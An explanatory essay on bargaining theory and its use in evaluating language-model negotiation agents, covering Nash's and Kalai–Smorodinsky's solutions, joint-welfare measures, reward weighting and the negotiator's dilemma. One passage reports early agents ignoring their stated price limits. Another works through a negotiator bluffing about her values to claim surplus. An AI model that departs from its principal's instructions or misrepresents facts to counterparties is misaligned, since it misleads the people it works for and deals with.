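# Joint and individual utility in negotiation between AI agents

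## Negotiation as a game of partly shared interests

In a negotiation, two or more parties try to settle the terms of an agreement that each would prefer to no agreement. Firms negotiate over prices, unions and employers over wages, and married couples over household chores. The parties have a reason to cooperate, because they all lose something without an agreement, but they also compete, because better terms for one are often worse for another. Economists call the value of an outcome to a party its utility. A party that bargains hard may increase its own utility while reducing the parties' combined utility.

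Software has begun to do some of this bargaining. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that the American retailer Walmart uses a negotiation agent from Pactum, which claims on its website that Walmart has used the agent to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. An earlier article in Czech, Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, cites Walmart's own figures, which show deals with about 68 percent of the suppliers it approached and an average saving of 3 percent. These figures measure how often the two sides agreed and what Walmart gained, but not what the suppliers gained or lost. Other things being equal, a longer payment term is worse for the supplier, who has to wait longer for the money.

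### Utility, surplus and the disagreement point

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) starts with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell hers for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000 for it. At any price in between, both come out ahead, so they share an interest in trading. But each extra pound Mohan pays goes to Aruna, so they disagree about the price. Muthoo defines a bargaining situation more generally as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how to cooperate.

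The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. If Aruna keeps her house and Mohan keeps his money, both gain zero. The surplus is the parties' total gain from an agreement, measured from that point, and here it is £20,000. At a price of £60,000 each of them gains £10,000; at £69,000 Aruna gains £19,000 and Mohan £1,000. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) points out that the total doesn't depend on the price. If the buyer values the item at *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and the price is *p*, then the buyer gains *v* − *p*, the seller gains *p* − *c*, and together they gain *v* − *c*. When price is the only issue, the parties can lose surplus by failing to trade or by trading late, but no choice of price increases it.

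The disagreement point is not always zero. In a variation of Muthoo's example, the housing market may pick up while Aruna and Mohan are still negotiating. If the talks then failed, Aruna would sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan would buy a different house at a gain of £7,000. They could make £20,000 together but £10,000 apart, so they are in effect bargaining over the other £10,000. The price has to fall between £53,000 and £63,000, because outside that range one of them would do better without a deal.

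The house sale is easy to score because its outcomes can be measured in money. For goods without a price, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses numerical utilities, which assign higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. The utility of a gamble between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, weighted by the odds. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the preferences they describe. Nash used some of this freedom to set both bargainers' utilities to zero at the disagreement point. The size of the unit is still arbitrary, so adding one person's utility to another's makes sense only after somebody has chosen a common scale.

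Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who each start with some goods and no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. If they don't trade, each keeps what he has, so Nash measures gains from that starting point. In his solution, Bill trades four of his five goods for three of Jack's four. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. Unlike in the house sale, the size of the surplus depends on which deal they choose, because six of the nine goods are worth more to one man than to the other.

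Nash then drew each possible agreement as a point on a graph, with each party's utility on its own axis. These points form the set of feasible outcomes. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the two-person problem using only this set and the disagreement point.

### Between pure coordination and pure conflict

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its early successes came with zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) complained that theorists had applied the methods of these games to wage disputes, threats of war and traffic jams, where they gave much less insight. He proposed a range of games with the zero-sum game at one end and the pure coordination game,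 in which the players rank all the outcomes identically, at the other.

Schelling illustrated the range from pure conflict to pure coordination with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize whenever they get off at the same station, whichever station it is, the game is pure coordination. If both win only when they meet, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another, they need each other but disagree about where to meet. Schelling took this last version as the model of bargaining and called it a mixed-motive game. The name is slightly misleading, since a player in such a game may know exactly what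 he wants. "Mixed" describes his relation to the other player, who is both partner and opponent.

Schelling tells the games apart using the same kind of graph as Nash. In pure conflict, all outcomes lie on a line that slopes down, so any move that is better for one player is worse for the other. In pure coordination, they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed-motive game, the line between at least one pair of outcomes slopes up, meaning both players prefer the same outcome of the two, and the line between at least one other pair slopes down.

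Almost all decisions that involve several people mix shared and conflicting interests, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), which accompanied Schelling's Nobel prize. On Schelling's account, this is true even of a team with a single goal once one member can threaten to sabotage the work unless the others pay him. In bargaining, each side must weigh a larger share against the risk of ending with nothing. A politician may get better terms by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, because the other side must then give way or lose the deal. If both sides make incompatible promises of this kind, the result may be an impasse, a negotiation that ends without agreement.

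### Ana, Ben and the Deal or No Deal game

Much of the research on negotiating language models uses a game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects, made up of books, hats and balls, and have to divide all of them. Each player has a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The lists are random, except that the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player and every object is worth something to at least one of them. Some objects are worth something to both, so the players can never both get 10. They chat in ordinary language until one of them signals that they have a deal, and then each separately states what it was. If the statements conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

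*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) adapted the game's ending for language models. Either player can stop the conversation by submitting a private proposal for what it will take. The other must then submit its own proposal without further discussion, and the deal counts only if the two proposals add up exactly to the pool.

Take a pool of one book, two hats and three balls, and two players called Ana and Ben. Their values per object are these:

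| | Book | Hat | Ball | Whole pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The disagreement point is (0, 0), with Ana's points written first. Three of the possible agreements look like this:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Points (Ana, Ben) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the book, one hat, one ball | one hat, two balls | (5, 4) | 9 |
| both hats | the book, three balls | (6, 10) | 16 |
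| both hats, three balls | the book | (9, 4) | 13 |

The (5, 4) deal splits each kind of object as evenly as possible and gives each player three objects. Both players do better at (6, 10), where each object goes to whoever values it more, even though the even split looks fair. Ana gains one point and Ben gains six. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another, so (5, 4) is not Pareto-optimal.

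The rules make the pool worth 10 points to each player, so the two scores have a common scale, which Nash's utilities lack, and can be added together. The total of 16 is not unusual for this game. Liao and colleagues calculate that players who always found the division with the highest total would average 15 points between them. The highest total possible in any pool is 19.

Of the 24 ways to divide this pool, five are Pareto-optimal. Hats are worth nothing to Ben, so any division that leaves him one can be improved by giving it to Ana. If she gets both hats and nothing else, the outcome is (6, 10), for a total of 16. Each ball she also gets adds one point to her score and takes two from his, so the next outcomes are (7, 8), (8, 6) and (9, 4), with totals of 15, 14 and 13. The book also adds one point to her score but takes four from his, so giving it to her is Pareto-optimal only if she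 has all the balls too. That outcome is (10, 0), for a total of 10.

Pareto-optimality rules out (5, 4), but it gives no reason to choose (6, 10) over (9, 4), even though (9, 4) gives Ana only three more points and Ben six fewer. Roth calls Pareto-optimality a requirement of collective rationality and pairs it with individual rationality, which in his version requires an agreement to leave each party better off than no agreement would. He notes that neither requirement implies the other. In Ana and Ben's game, (10, 0) is Pareto-optimal but leaves Ben no better off than walking away. The agreement (5, 4) leaves both better off than no agreement but is not Pareto-optimal, and its total is seven points lower than that of (6, 10).

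By Schelling's test this is a mixed-motive game, because the step from (5, 4) to (6, 10) slopes up and the step from (6, 10) to (9, 4) slopes down. Schelling observed that secrecy is valuable in pure conflict and revelation is valuable in pure coordination. A mixed-motive game involves both, which makes conversation awkward. Ana would like Ben to know that she wants the hats, since that helps them both improve on the even split. She has less reason to tell him that a ball is worth only one point to her.

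People play the game fairly well. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers, who reached a deal in 80.1 percent of them. Of those deals, 76.9 percent were Pareto-optimal. In the rest, nearly one in four, at least one player could have got more without leaving the other with less.

### How a language model gets an objective

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and act on its surroundings, with little to no human oversight. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions. Such an agent negotiates on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, by reading the other side's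 latest message and writing the next one.

The simplest way to give the agent an objective is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts. Deng and colleagues set two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to haggle over a single item. The seller's prompt stated its role, its objective ("your goal is to get the highest possible price for the item"), and the lowest price it could accept. The buyer's prompt mirrored this. In early runs the agents tended to compromise on their limits, and sometimes treated the lowest acceptable price as a target. The researchers had to add repeated instructions that the limit was absolute, after which the behaviour almost disappeared. They expected later models to need fewer such instructions. Still, the early runs show that an agent may not pursue the objective in its prompt as its author meant it.

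The other way is training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and has its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the human dialogues, then let it negotiate, with its own score as the reward. After each game, their method compares the agent's score with a running average of its past scores. A score above the average makes the words the agent used more probable, and a score below it makes them less probable. Words near the end of the conversation are weighted more heavily. Suppose that an agent in Ana's position has been averaging 6 points. A game that ends at (9, 4) counts as +3 and strengthens whatever the agent said in it. A game that ends at (6, 10) counts as 0, because the agent's score equals its average and Ben's points are not part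 of the calculation.

Training of this kind takes thousands of games, more than people want to play, so the model usually plays against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Lewis and colleagues kept one copy fixed while the other learned, because the copies' language drifted away from human English when both learned. In Liao and colleagues' simpler procedure, two copies play 500 games, the program keeps the dialogues with above-average rewards, and the model trains on them. This cycle repeats up to ten times.

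Self-play became well known through systems for zero-sum games, such as AlphaGo. In certain two-player zero-sum games, it provably reaches optimal play given enough computing power and a large enough model. Liao and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not hold when the model has to cooperate with people. One reason is that mixed-motive games require coordination, and two copies of a model can settle on habits that work between them but that nobody else shares.

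In either procedure, the reward can be the agent's own score plus the other player's points multiplied by a positive or negative weight. If the weight is positive and large enough, an agent in Ana's position would do better to aim for (6, 10) than for (9, 4).

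## A party's own utility, the joint total and the objective an agent is given

When an agent negotiates a deal for Ana, it is easy to confuse the deal's value to Ana, its combined value to Ana and Ben, and the score the agent is trying to raise.

Own utility is the value a party places on an outcome, not counting any weight placed on the other side's gains. Ana's own utility is *u*₁ and Ben's is *u*₂, so at (6, 10), *u*₁ is 6 and *u*₂ is 10. Joint welfare, *W*(*u*₁, *u*₂), combines these into a single measure of how well the two negotiators do together, excluding everyone else. The usual measure is the sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂, though there are others. The assigned objective, *R*₁, is what Ana's agent is trained or told to maximise.

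Liao and colleagues use a family of objectives with one adjustable number:

*R*₁ = *u*₁ + λ*u*₂

The weight λ runs from −1 to 1, and the other agent's objective is *R*₂ = *u*₂ + λ*u*₁. At λ = 1 both agents maximise the same total, so the game is pure coordination in Schelling's sense. At λ = −1 each agent's reward is the negative of the other's, so the game is zero-sum. At λ = 0 each agent counts only its own side's points, as in the original Deal or No Deal.

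Moving an object from Ben to Ana adds her value for it to *u*₁ and subtracts his from *u*₂, so it raises *R*₁ only if her value is greater than λ times his. The book is worth 1 to Ana and 4 to Ben, so moving it to her raises *R*₁ only if λ is below 1/4. Each ball is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, so moving one raises *R*₁ only if λ is below 1/2. The hats are worth nothing to Ben, so moving them to Ana raises *R*₁ for any λ.

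Here is what *R*₁ comes to for some of the deals:

| Points (Ana, Ben) | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no deal (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 1 | 5 | 6.6 | 9 |
| (6, 10) | −4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| (9, 4) | 5 | 9 | 10.6 | 13 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The highest number in each column marks the deal the agent would choose if Ben had no say. Since Ben can refuse, a self-interested agent that wants (10, 0) will usually have to accept less. Liao and colleagues note that λ can vary continuously between competition and cooperation, but the agent's favourite deal changes only at λ = 1/4 and λ = 1/2. In this pool, an agent with λ = 0.6 has the same favourite as a fully cooperative one.

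A negative weight can make an agent prefer an outcome that gives both players less. At λ = −1, the agent prefers both the even split (5, 4) and no deal to (6, 10). It prefers the even split to (6, 10) at any weight below −1/6, and prefers even no deal at any weight below −0.6.

The table also shows why rewards under different weights are not comparable. The (6, 10) deal earns Ana's agent −4, 6, 10 or 16, depending on the weight, while Ana gets her two hats and 6 points every time. Adding the two agents' rewards doesn't make them comparable, because *R*₁ + *R*₂ equals (1 + λ) times the joint total, which is zero for every deal when λ = −1. To compare agents trained with different weights, one has to convert their rewards back into own utilities.

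### Three measures of joint welfare

The sum counts every point equally, whoever gets it. The Nash product multiplies the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. It is zero if either party gains nothing, and for a given total gain it is largest when the two gains are equal. The maximin rule selects the deal where the smaller of the two gains is largest.

The last three columns below repeat the calculation with each of Ana's points counted as three.

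| Points (Ana, Ben) | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Sum, Ana × 3 | Product, Ana × 3 | Smaller gain, Ana × 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 10) | **16** | **60** | 6 | 28 | **180** | **10** |
| (7, 8) | 15 | 56 | **7** | 29 | 168 | 8 |
| (8, 6) | 14 | 48 | 6 | 30 | 144 | 6 |
| (9, 4) | 13 | 36 | 4 | **31** | 108 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the original units, the sum and the product are both highest at (6, 10). Maximin favours (7, 8), where Ben gives up a ball worth 2 to him so that Ana, who has less, gets 1 more. Among worse deals, the sum ranks (10, 0) above the even split (5, 4), by 10 to 9, but the product ranks the even split higher, by 20 to 0.

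The deal with the largest total gain does not always have the largest product of gains, as Nash's example of a barter between Bill and Jack shows. Weiss and Helmedag point out that Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4 instead of 12 and 5, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes the Nash product as somewhere between the sum and maximin.

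The tripled columns describe the same preferences in different units. The sum is now highest at the (9, 4) division, because a ball adds 3 to the sum if Ana gets it and 2 if Ben does. The maximin choice shifts toward Ben, to the (6, 10) division, because Ana now appears to be the better-off party. The product triples in every row, so its ranking stays the same.

The effect of the weight λ also depends on the units. If Ana's units are tripled, giving her a ball raises her agent's objective whenever 3 is greater than 2λ, which is true for every λ up to 1. Calling λ = 1 "fully cooperative" therefore makes sense only if the two parties' utilities are on a common scale.

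### Putting two people's utilities on one scale

Nothing Ana does could show that her original units were right and the tripled ones wrong. Anyone using the sum therefore has to judge whether one more point for Ana matters more than two fewer for Ben, and anyone using maximin has to judge which of them is worse off. People often make such judgements, though many economists and philosophers have argued that the judgements are meaningless because we know too little about other minds.

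Researchers who need a number usually put the parties' utilities on a common scale by measuring them in money or by normalising them, which means rescaling each party's utilities to a standard range. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use money in *From Chats to Markets*. In their test, AgenticPay, language-model agents negotiate over phones, meal deliveries, taxi rides and flats. A buyer's utility is the most they would pay for the basic item, minus the price, plus a money value for each of the other terms, such as delivery speed. A seller's utility is the price minus the cost, plus the seller's own money values for those terms. Adding the two cancels the price, as it did in the house sale.

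A joint total measured in money treats a pound as equally important to whoever has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry criticises cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for things, for this assumption. Rich people will pay a lot for whatever they want, so such a total tends to favour them. The assumption may be harmless between two large companies, but it is harder to defend between a landlord and a tenant if the tenant would pay little for an extra month's notice only because she has little money.

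Deal or No Deal normalises utility by making the whole pool worth 10 points to each player. This assumes that getting everything would be equally good for both. If Ana loved hats and Ben hardly cared about any of the objects, the pool would still be worth 10 points to each of them. Liu and colleagues also normalise, but they divide both parties' gains by the same number, the largest joint surplus available. This makes gains from a taxi ride comparable with gains from a flat rental, while a given sum of money still counts equally for buyer and seller.

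The Nash product needs no common scale, but this means leaving out some information that seems relevant. Suppose two parties are competing for a prize they can't divide. In one case, the prize pays a dollar to whichever party wins. In the other, it pays a dollar if one party wins and ten dollars if the other does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, Nash's solution is a fifty-fifty lottery in both cases. If dollars are the right scale, the lottery in the unequal case has an expected total of $5.50, against $10 for giving the prize to the party who gets more from it.

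### Nash's axioms and the Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Nash derived the product from four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution to a bargaining problem should meet:

- **Pareto-optimality.** This rules out deals such as (5, 4).
- **Symmetry.** If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change which deal is the solution.
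- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing deals other than the solution doesn't change the solution.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. It selects the deal with the largest value of (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point. Nash also let the parties agree to gambles between deals, but in Ana and Ben's game no gamble has a higher product than (6, 10).

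Most of the criticism concerns the fourth axiom. Suppose Ana were not allowed to take the book or any of the balls. Then (6, 10) would be the best deal for both players, and neither would concede anything. Without the ban, Ana could get up to 10, so she gives up 4 points at (6, 10) while Ben gives up none. Nash's rule selects (6, 10) in both cases. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected that a rule like this ignores the relative size of the parties' sacrifices. David Gauthier's *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) criticizes the same axiom.

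Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben that maximum is 10 each. No single division gives them equal fractions, but a gamble with a two-thirds chance of (7, 8) and a one-third chance of (8, 6) gives each an average of 7⅓. Without gambles, the nearest equivalent is (7, 8), which makes the smaller fraction as large as possible, at 7/10.

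The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also the maximin deal, because both players have the same maximum in this game. If Ana's units are tripled, the two rules give different deals. Her maximum becomes 30, but her fraction of it at each deal stays the same, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also avoids a strange result of the Nash solution. Suppose that in a different game Ana and Ben can reach (7.5, 7.5), (10, 0), (0, 10) or any gamble between them. The Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5), with a product of 56.25. Now (10, 7) becomes possible as well, so giving Ana 10 leaves Ben with 7 instead of nothing. The Nash solution moves to (10, 7), where the product is 70, and Ben's utility falls from 7.5 to 7 even though his options have improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each player's average utility rises from 7.5 to about 7.7.

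The drawback is that deals nobody would sign can affect the outcome. Ben has no reason to accept (10, 0), but including it in the list helps set Ana's claim. A party could therefore gain by getting extreme options added to the list.

Gauthier defended a rule that compares what fraction of its maximum possible gain each party gets, and selects the deal where the smallest fraction is as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explains that this rule matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for two parties but can differ from it for three or more. After a larger group agrees on a deal under Gauthier's rule, some members may find that applying the rule again among themselves gives a different division. Nash's solution doesn't have this problem. The main entry, *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), concludes that no solution is clearly the best, because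 each gives up some condition that seems reasonable.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Utilitarians added up people's happiness long before anyone gave a good argument for doing so. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no justification for it in Bentham and hardly any in Mill. By 1955, when the economist John Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, economists had largely given up the simple version of the idea, in which utilities are quantities that anyone can intuitively measure and compare.

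One of Harsanyi's arguments uses an impartial observer, who must choose a deal without knowing which party she will be. If she has an even chance of being Ana or Ben, (6, 10) gives her 8 points on average and (7, 8) gives her 7.5. An observer who maximises her average will always choose the deal with the highest sum. But an observer who is very cautious about points may prefer (7, 8), which guarantees her at least 7. If she is cautious enough, the argument supports maximin instead, the rule that the philosopher John Rawls thought people would choose behind such a veil of ignorance.

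Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem about gambles. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the weighted average that Nash also used, and an overall ranking of what is better for everyone taken together does the same. Suppose also that a gamble at least as good as another for every person is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for somebody. Then the overall ranking must follow the sum of the individual utilities, given a suitable choice of units for each person.

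That last condition matters a lot for Ana and Ben, because a planner who uses their original units will rank (6, 10) first and one who triples Ana's will rank (9, 4) first. Both planners satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. So the theorem supports adding utilities once there is a common scale, but it doesn't determine what that scale is.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi gave no reason to think the theorem's utilities, which come from how people rank gambles, measure well-being. If Ana would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing, her utility for 5 points must be more than half her utility for 10. This might only show that she dislikes risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one, so there was no independent scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. On her view, the dispute is mostly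 about words. Even if she is right, her reply concerns the scale for one person and doesn't establish how Ana's units compare with Ben's.

The economist Peter Diamond's objection is about fairness. Suppose only one of two people can have some good, and the planner is indifferent between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). A planner who maximises expected utility must then also be indifferent between giving the good to one person and tossing a coin for it. Most people would call the coin toss fairer because it gives both a chance, but an agent that maximises the expected sum has no reason to offer it.

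None of these arguments settles which measure to use. Below, joint welfare means the sum unless otherwise stated, mostly because the games have a built-in scale. Any result given as a total depends on that scale.

### Principals who care about the other side

Own utility excludes concern for the other party, even when one party does care about the other, so that the joint total counts each gain only once. Suppose Ana is fond of Ben and values each of his points at half of one of hers. Her full preferences are then *u*₁ + ½*u*₂. If a planner adds these to Ben's own utility, the total is *u*₁ + 1½*u*₂, which counts part of Ben's gain twice. An object worth 5 to Ana and 4 to Ben would go to Ben, because Ana's concern for him raises his 4 to 6.

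Spite has the opposite effect. If each point Ben gets bothers Ana as much as losing 0.6 of a point herself, the same calculation gives *u*₁ + 0.4*u*₂. As in the λ = 0.4 column, (9, 4) then ranks above (6, 10), so Ana gets three extra balls because of her spite. If both players care about each other equally, the double counting multiplies every total by the same number and doesn't change the ranking, but there is no reason to expect equal concern.

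A similar question comes up in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on economic justice notes that Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern field, left it unclear whether those preferences should be people's tastes over what they consume or their ethical views about how everyone should fare. Tastes are the better choice for measuring joint welfare in a negotiation, because using them counts each person's gain only once.

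Ana's agent should still take her affection into account, and should do so through λ. An agent with λ = 1/2 represents her preferences exactly. If the values she reports already include her affection, and her agent also has λ = 1/2, Ben's points get a weight of 1. The agent would then give Ben all the balls, although Ana is indifferent about who gets them.

Some concern for the other side is self-interest. A retailer may want a supplier to stay in business only because it will need the goods next year, and that benefit is part of the retailer's own utility. It can be hard to tell how much of a company's generosity is self-interested.

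### Weak fallbacks and lopsided deals

Suppose Ana has an offer elsewhere worth 5 points, while Ben still has nothing to fall back on. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (5, 0). The deal with the highest sum is still (6, 10), but Ana now gains only 1 point from it. At (8, 6) she gains 3 and Ben gains 6, and the product of their gains, 18, is the highest available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects (8, 6), where each gets three-fifths of their maximum gain. Maximin selects (9, 4), which gives Ana even more and leaves each with a gain of 4.

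So the rule meant to protect the worse-off party now gives Ben, who has the weaker fallback, a worse result than the other rules do. This happens because the rule compares gains. If it compared the players' final points, it would still select (7, 8).

The house sale works the same way. When the parties can divide money freely, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them equal gains, so Aruna and Mohan would trade at £60,000 if neither had a fallback. If Aruna has a fallback worth £3,000 and Mohan has one worth £7,000, they split the remaining £10,000 equally and the price falls to £58,000.

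Philosophers call this a threat advantage, because a party that would lose less from a breakdown can use the threat of one to get better terms. Letting this advantage affect the result is reasonable in a prediction of what bargainers will agree to, but more doubtful in a measure of how well they do together, because it builds their relative power into the standard. Brian Barry called the resulting theory "justice as mutual advantage", and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on economic justice finds it unsatisfactory by even a minimal standard of impartiality. The sum of the parties' utilities doesn't reward a strong fallback like this, but it doesn't protect a party with a weak one either.

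The joint total is also the same under some very lopsided deals, such as a house price of £69,000, which leaves Mohan only £1,000 of the surplus. The Nash product, however, falls from 100 million at £60,000 to 19 million at £69,000.

One defence of the sum is that the winners could compensate the losers. The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if they could do so, whether or not they do. If points were money, the move from (9, 4) to (6, 10) would pass his test, since Ben gains 6 and Ana loses 3. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is that if Ben compensates Ana, both gain and the test is unnecessary, and if he doesn't, the fact that he could have does little for her. The sum is therefore easier to defend in a sale, where the parties can adjust the price, than in Deal or No Deal, where Ben has no money to pay Ana.

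### Changed values and changed instructions

Liao and colleagues keep the value of every object fixed and change only the reward. If training with λ = 1 leads Ana's agent to accept (6, 10) where it used to hold out for (9, 4), its reward rises from 9 to 16, but Ana's own utility falls from 9 to 6. She values the balls as much as before, so it would be wrong to report the higher reward as a benefit to her.

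A change in what Ana values is different from a change in λ, even if both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Ana's agent has λ = 0.4 and asks for both hats and all three balls, leaving Ben the book. Taking the balls lowers the joint total from 16 to 13. If instead a ball has become worth 3 points to Ana and her agent has λ = 1, it makes the same request, but taking the balls raises the total from 16 to 19. Ben sees only the request, so he cannot tell whether Ana's agent is selfish or Ana really wants the balls.

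## Creating value and claiming it

Ben can't see what a ball is worth to Ana, so she can ask for the balls even if she has little use for them. Negotiation researchers separate two effects that such a request can have. Creating value means raising the joint total, and claiming value means raising one's own share of it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures the first by the total pie, which is the surplus, and the second by a party's pie share, which is the fraction of the surplus that the party gets. At (6, 10) the pie is 16 and Ana's share is 37.5 percent. At (9, 4) the pie is 13 and her share is 69 percent. Ana may well prefer the smaller pie, since she gets 9 from it instead of 6.

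### When price is the only issue

In the house sale, Aruna and Mohan can only claim value, because the price divides the £20,000 surplus without changing it. Hard bargaining can still shrink the total by putting the sale at risk. Suppose Mohan would certainly pay £60,000 but accepts a final demand of £69,000 only six times in ten. He would gain £1,000 by accepting, but he may think Aruna is bluffing or resent the price. Aruna gains an average of £11,400 from the demand, more than the £10,000 she would have gained at the lower price, but the average total drops from £20,000 to £12,000. Aruna gains from the gamble because Mohan bears the whole loss, with his average gain falling from £10,000 to £600.

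### Trades across issues

Most contracts have terms other than the price, and these can change the total. In AgenticPay, where Liu and colleagues measure utility in money, the buyer's and the seller's utilities add up to

*V* − *C* + (*b*₁ + *s*₁)*t*₁ + (*b*₂ + *s*₂)*t*₂ + …

Here *V* is the most the buyer would pay for the basic item and *C* is the seller's cost. Each *t* is the level of some other term, such as the length of a lease, and the weights *b* and *s* are its money value per unit to the buyer and the seller, which may be negative. (A term with a few fixed options, such as a return policy, adds a set amount for each option.)

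Raising *t*₁ increases the total if *b*₁ + *s*₁ is positive and decreases it if *b*₁ + *s*₁ is negative. The contract with the highest total therefore has every such term at one end of its range.

For example, a tenant might be willing to pay up to $2,000 a month for a flat on a one-year lease, and the landlord to accept $1,600 or more. At $1,800, each gains $200 a month. They could also agree on a longer lease, of up to two years. Each extra month of lease is worth $10 on the monthly rent to the landlord, who dislikes looking for tenants, and costs the tenant the equivalent of $4. A two-year lease therefore adds 12 × $6 = $72 a month to their combined gain. If the rent drops to $1,716, each gains $236 a month. Both do better because the tenant gives up some freedom to move in return for lower rent, and the landlord values the longer lease more than she values that freedom.

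A trade like this depends on a difference between the parties. If the longer lease hurt the tenant exactly as much as it helped the landlord, they would have no reason to trade. Lax and Sebenius (2006) trace the first systematic work on the role of such differences in deal design to studies that Sebenius published in 1980 and 1984.

Ana and Ben have no money, so they can compensate each other only with objects. Starting from the even split, (5, 4), Ana can give Ben the book and her ball, which together are worth 2 points to her, for his hat, which is worth 3 to her. Ben gives up a hat that is worth nothing to him and gets objects worth 6 points. The swap takes them to (6, 10).

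Money also makes bluffing less wasteful. Suppose the tenant says that each extra month of lease costs her $9 rather than $4. The landlord still gains by paying for a longer lease, and if they split the apparent surplus, the rent falls to $1,686. She now gains $266 and he gains $206, but the total is still $472. If she says $11, however, the landlord sees no point in a longer lease, so they sign for one year and lose the $72 it would have added. Her bluff reduces the total only if she claims more than an extra month is worth to the landlord, and she doesn't know that amount.

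In Deal or No Deal, a successful bluff changes who gets which objects. Suppose Ana falsely tells Ben that each hat and each ball is worth 2 points to her and the book is worth nothing. Her claimed values add up to 10, as the rules require. A ball is actually worth more to Ben than to her, but it now appears to be worth the same to both, so Ben sees no loss in the total when she gets one. If she adds that she needs all three balls and he gives in, they end at (9, 4) instead of (6, 10). Ana gains 3 points, Ben loses 6, and the total falls from 16 to 13.

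### The negotiator's dilemma

Ana's bluff helps her most if Ben has been honest. David Lax and James Sebenius described the general problem in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), where they called it the negotiator's dilemma. Their argument has four steps:

1. To find good trades, the parties have to reveal what matters to them.
2. The other side can exploit what a party reveals.
3. So each party has a reason to conceal its priorities.
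4. If both conceal them, they miss good trades or fail to agree.

In the running example, open talk leads to (6, 10). If Ana bluffs and Ben is honest, they end up at (9, 4). If neither reveals anything useful, they may fall back on the even split, (5, 4). Ana does best by bluffing, but each of them does better when both are open than when both keep quiet.

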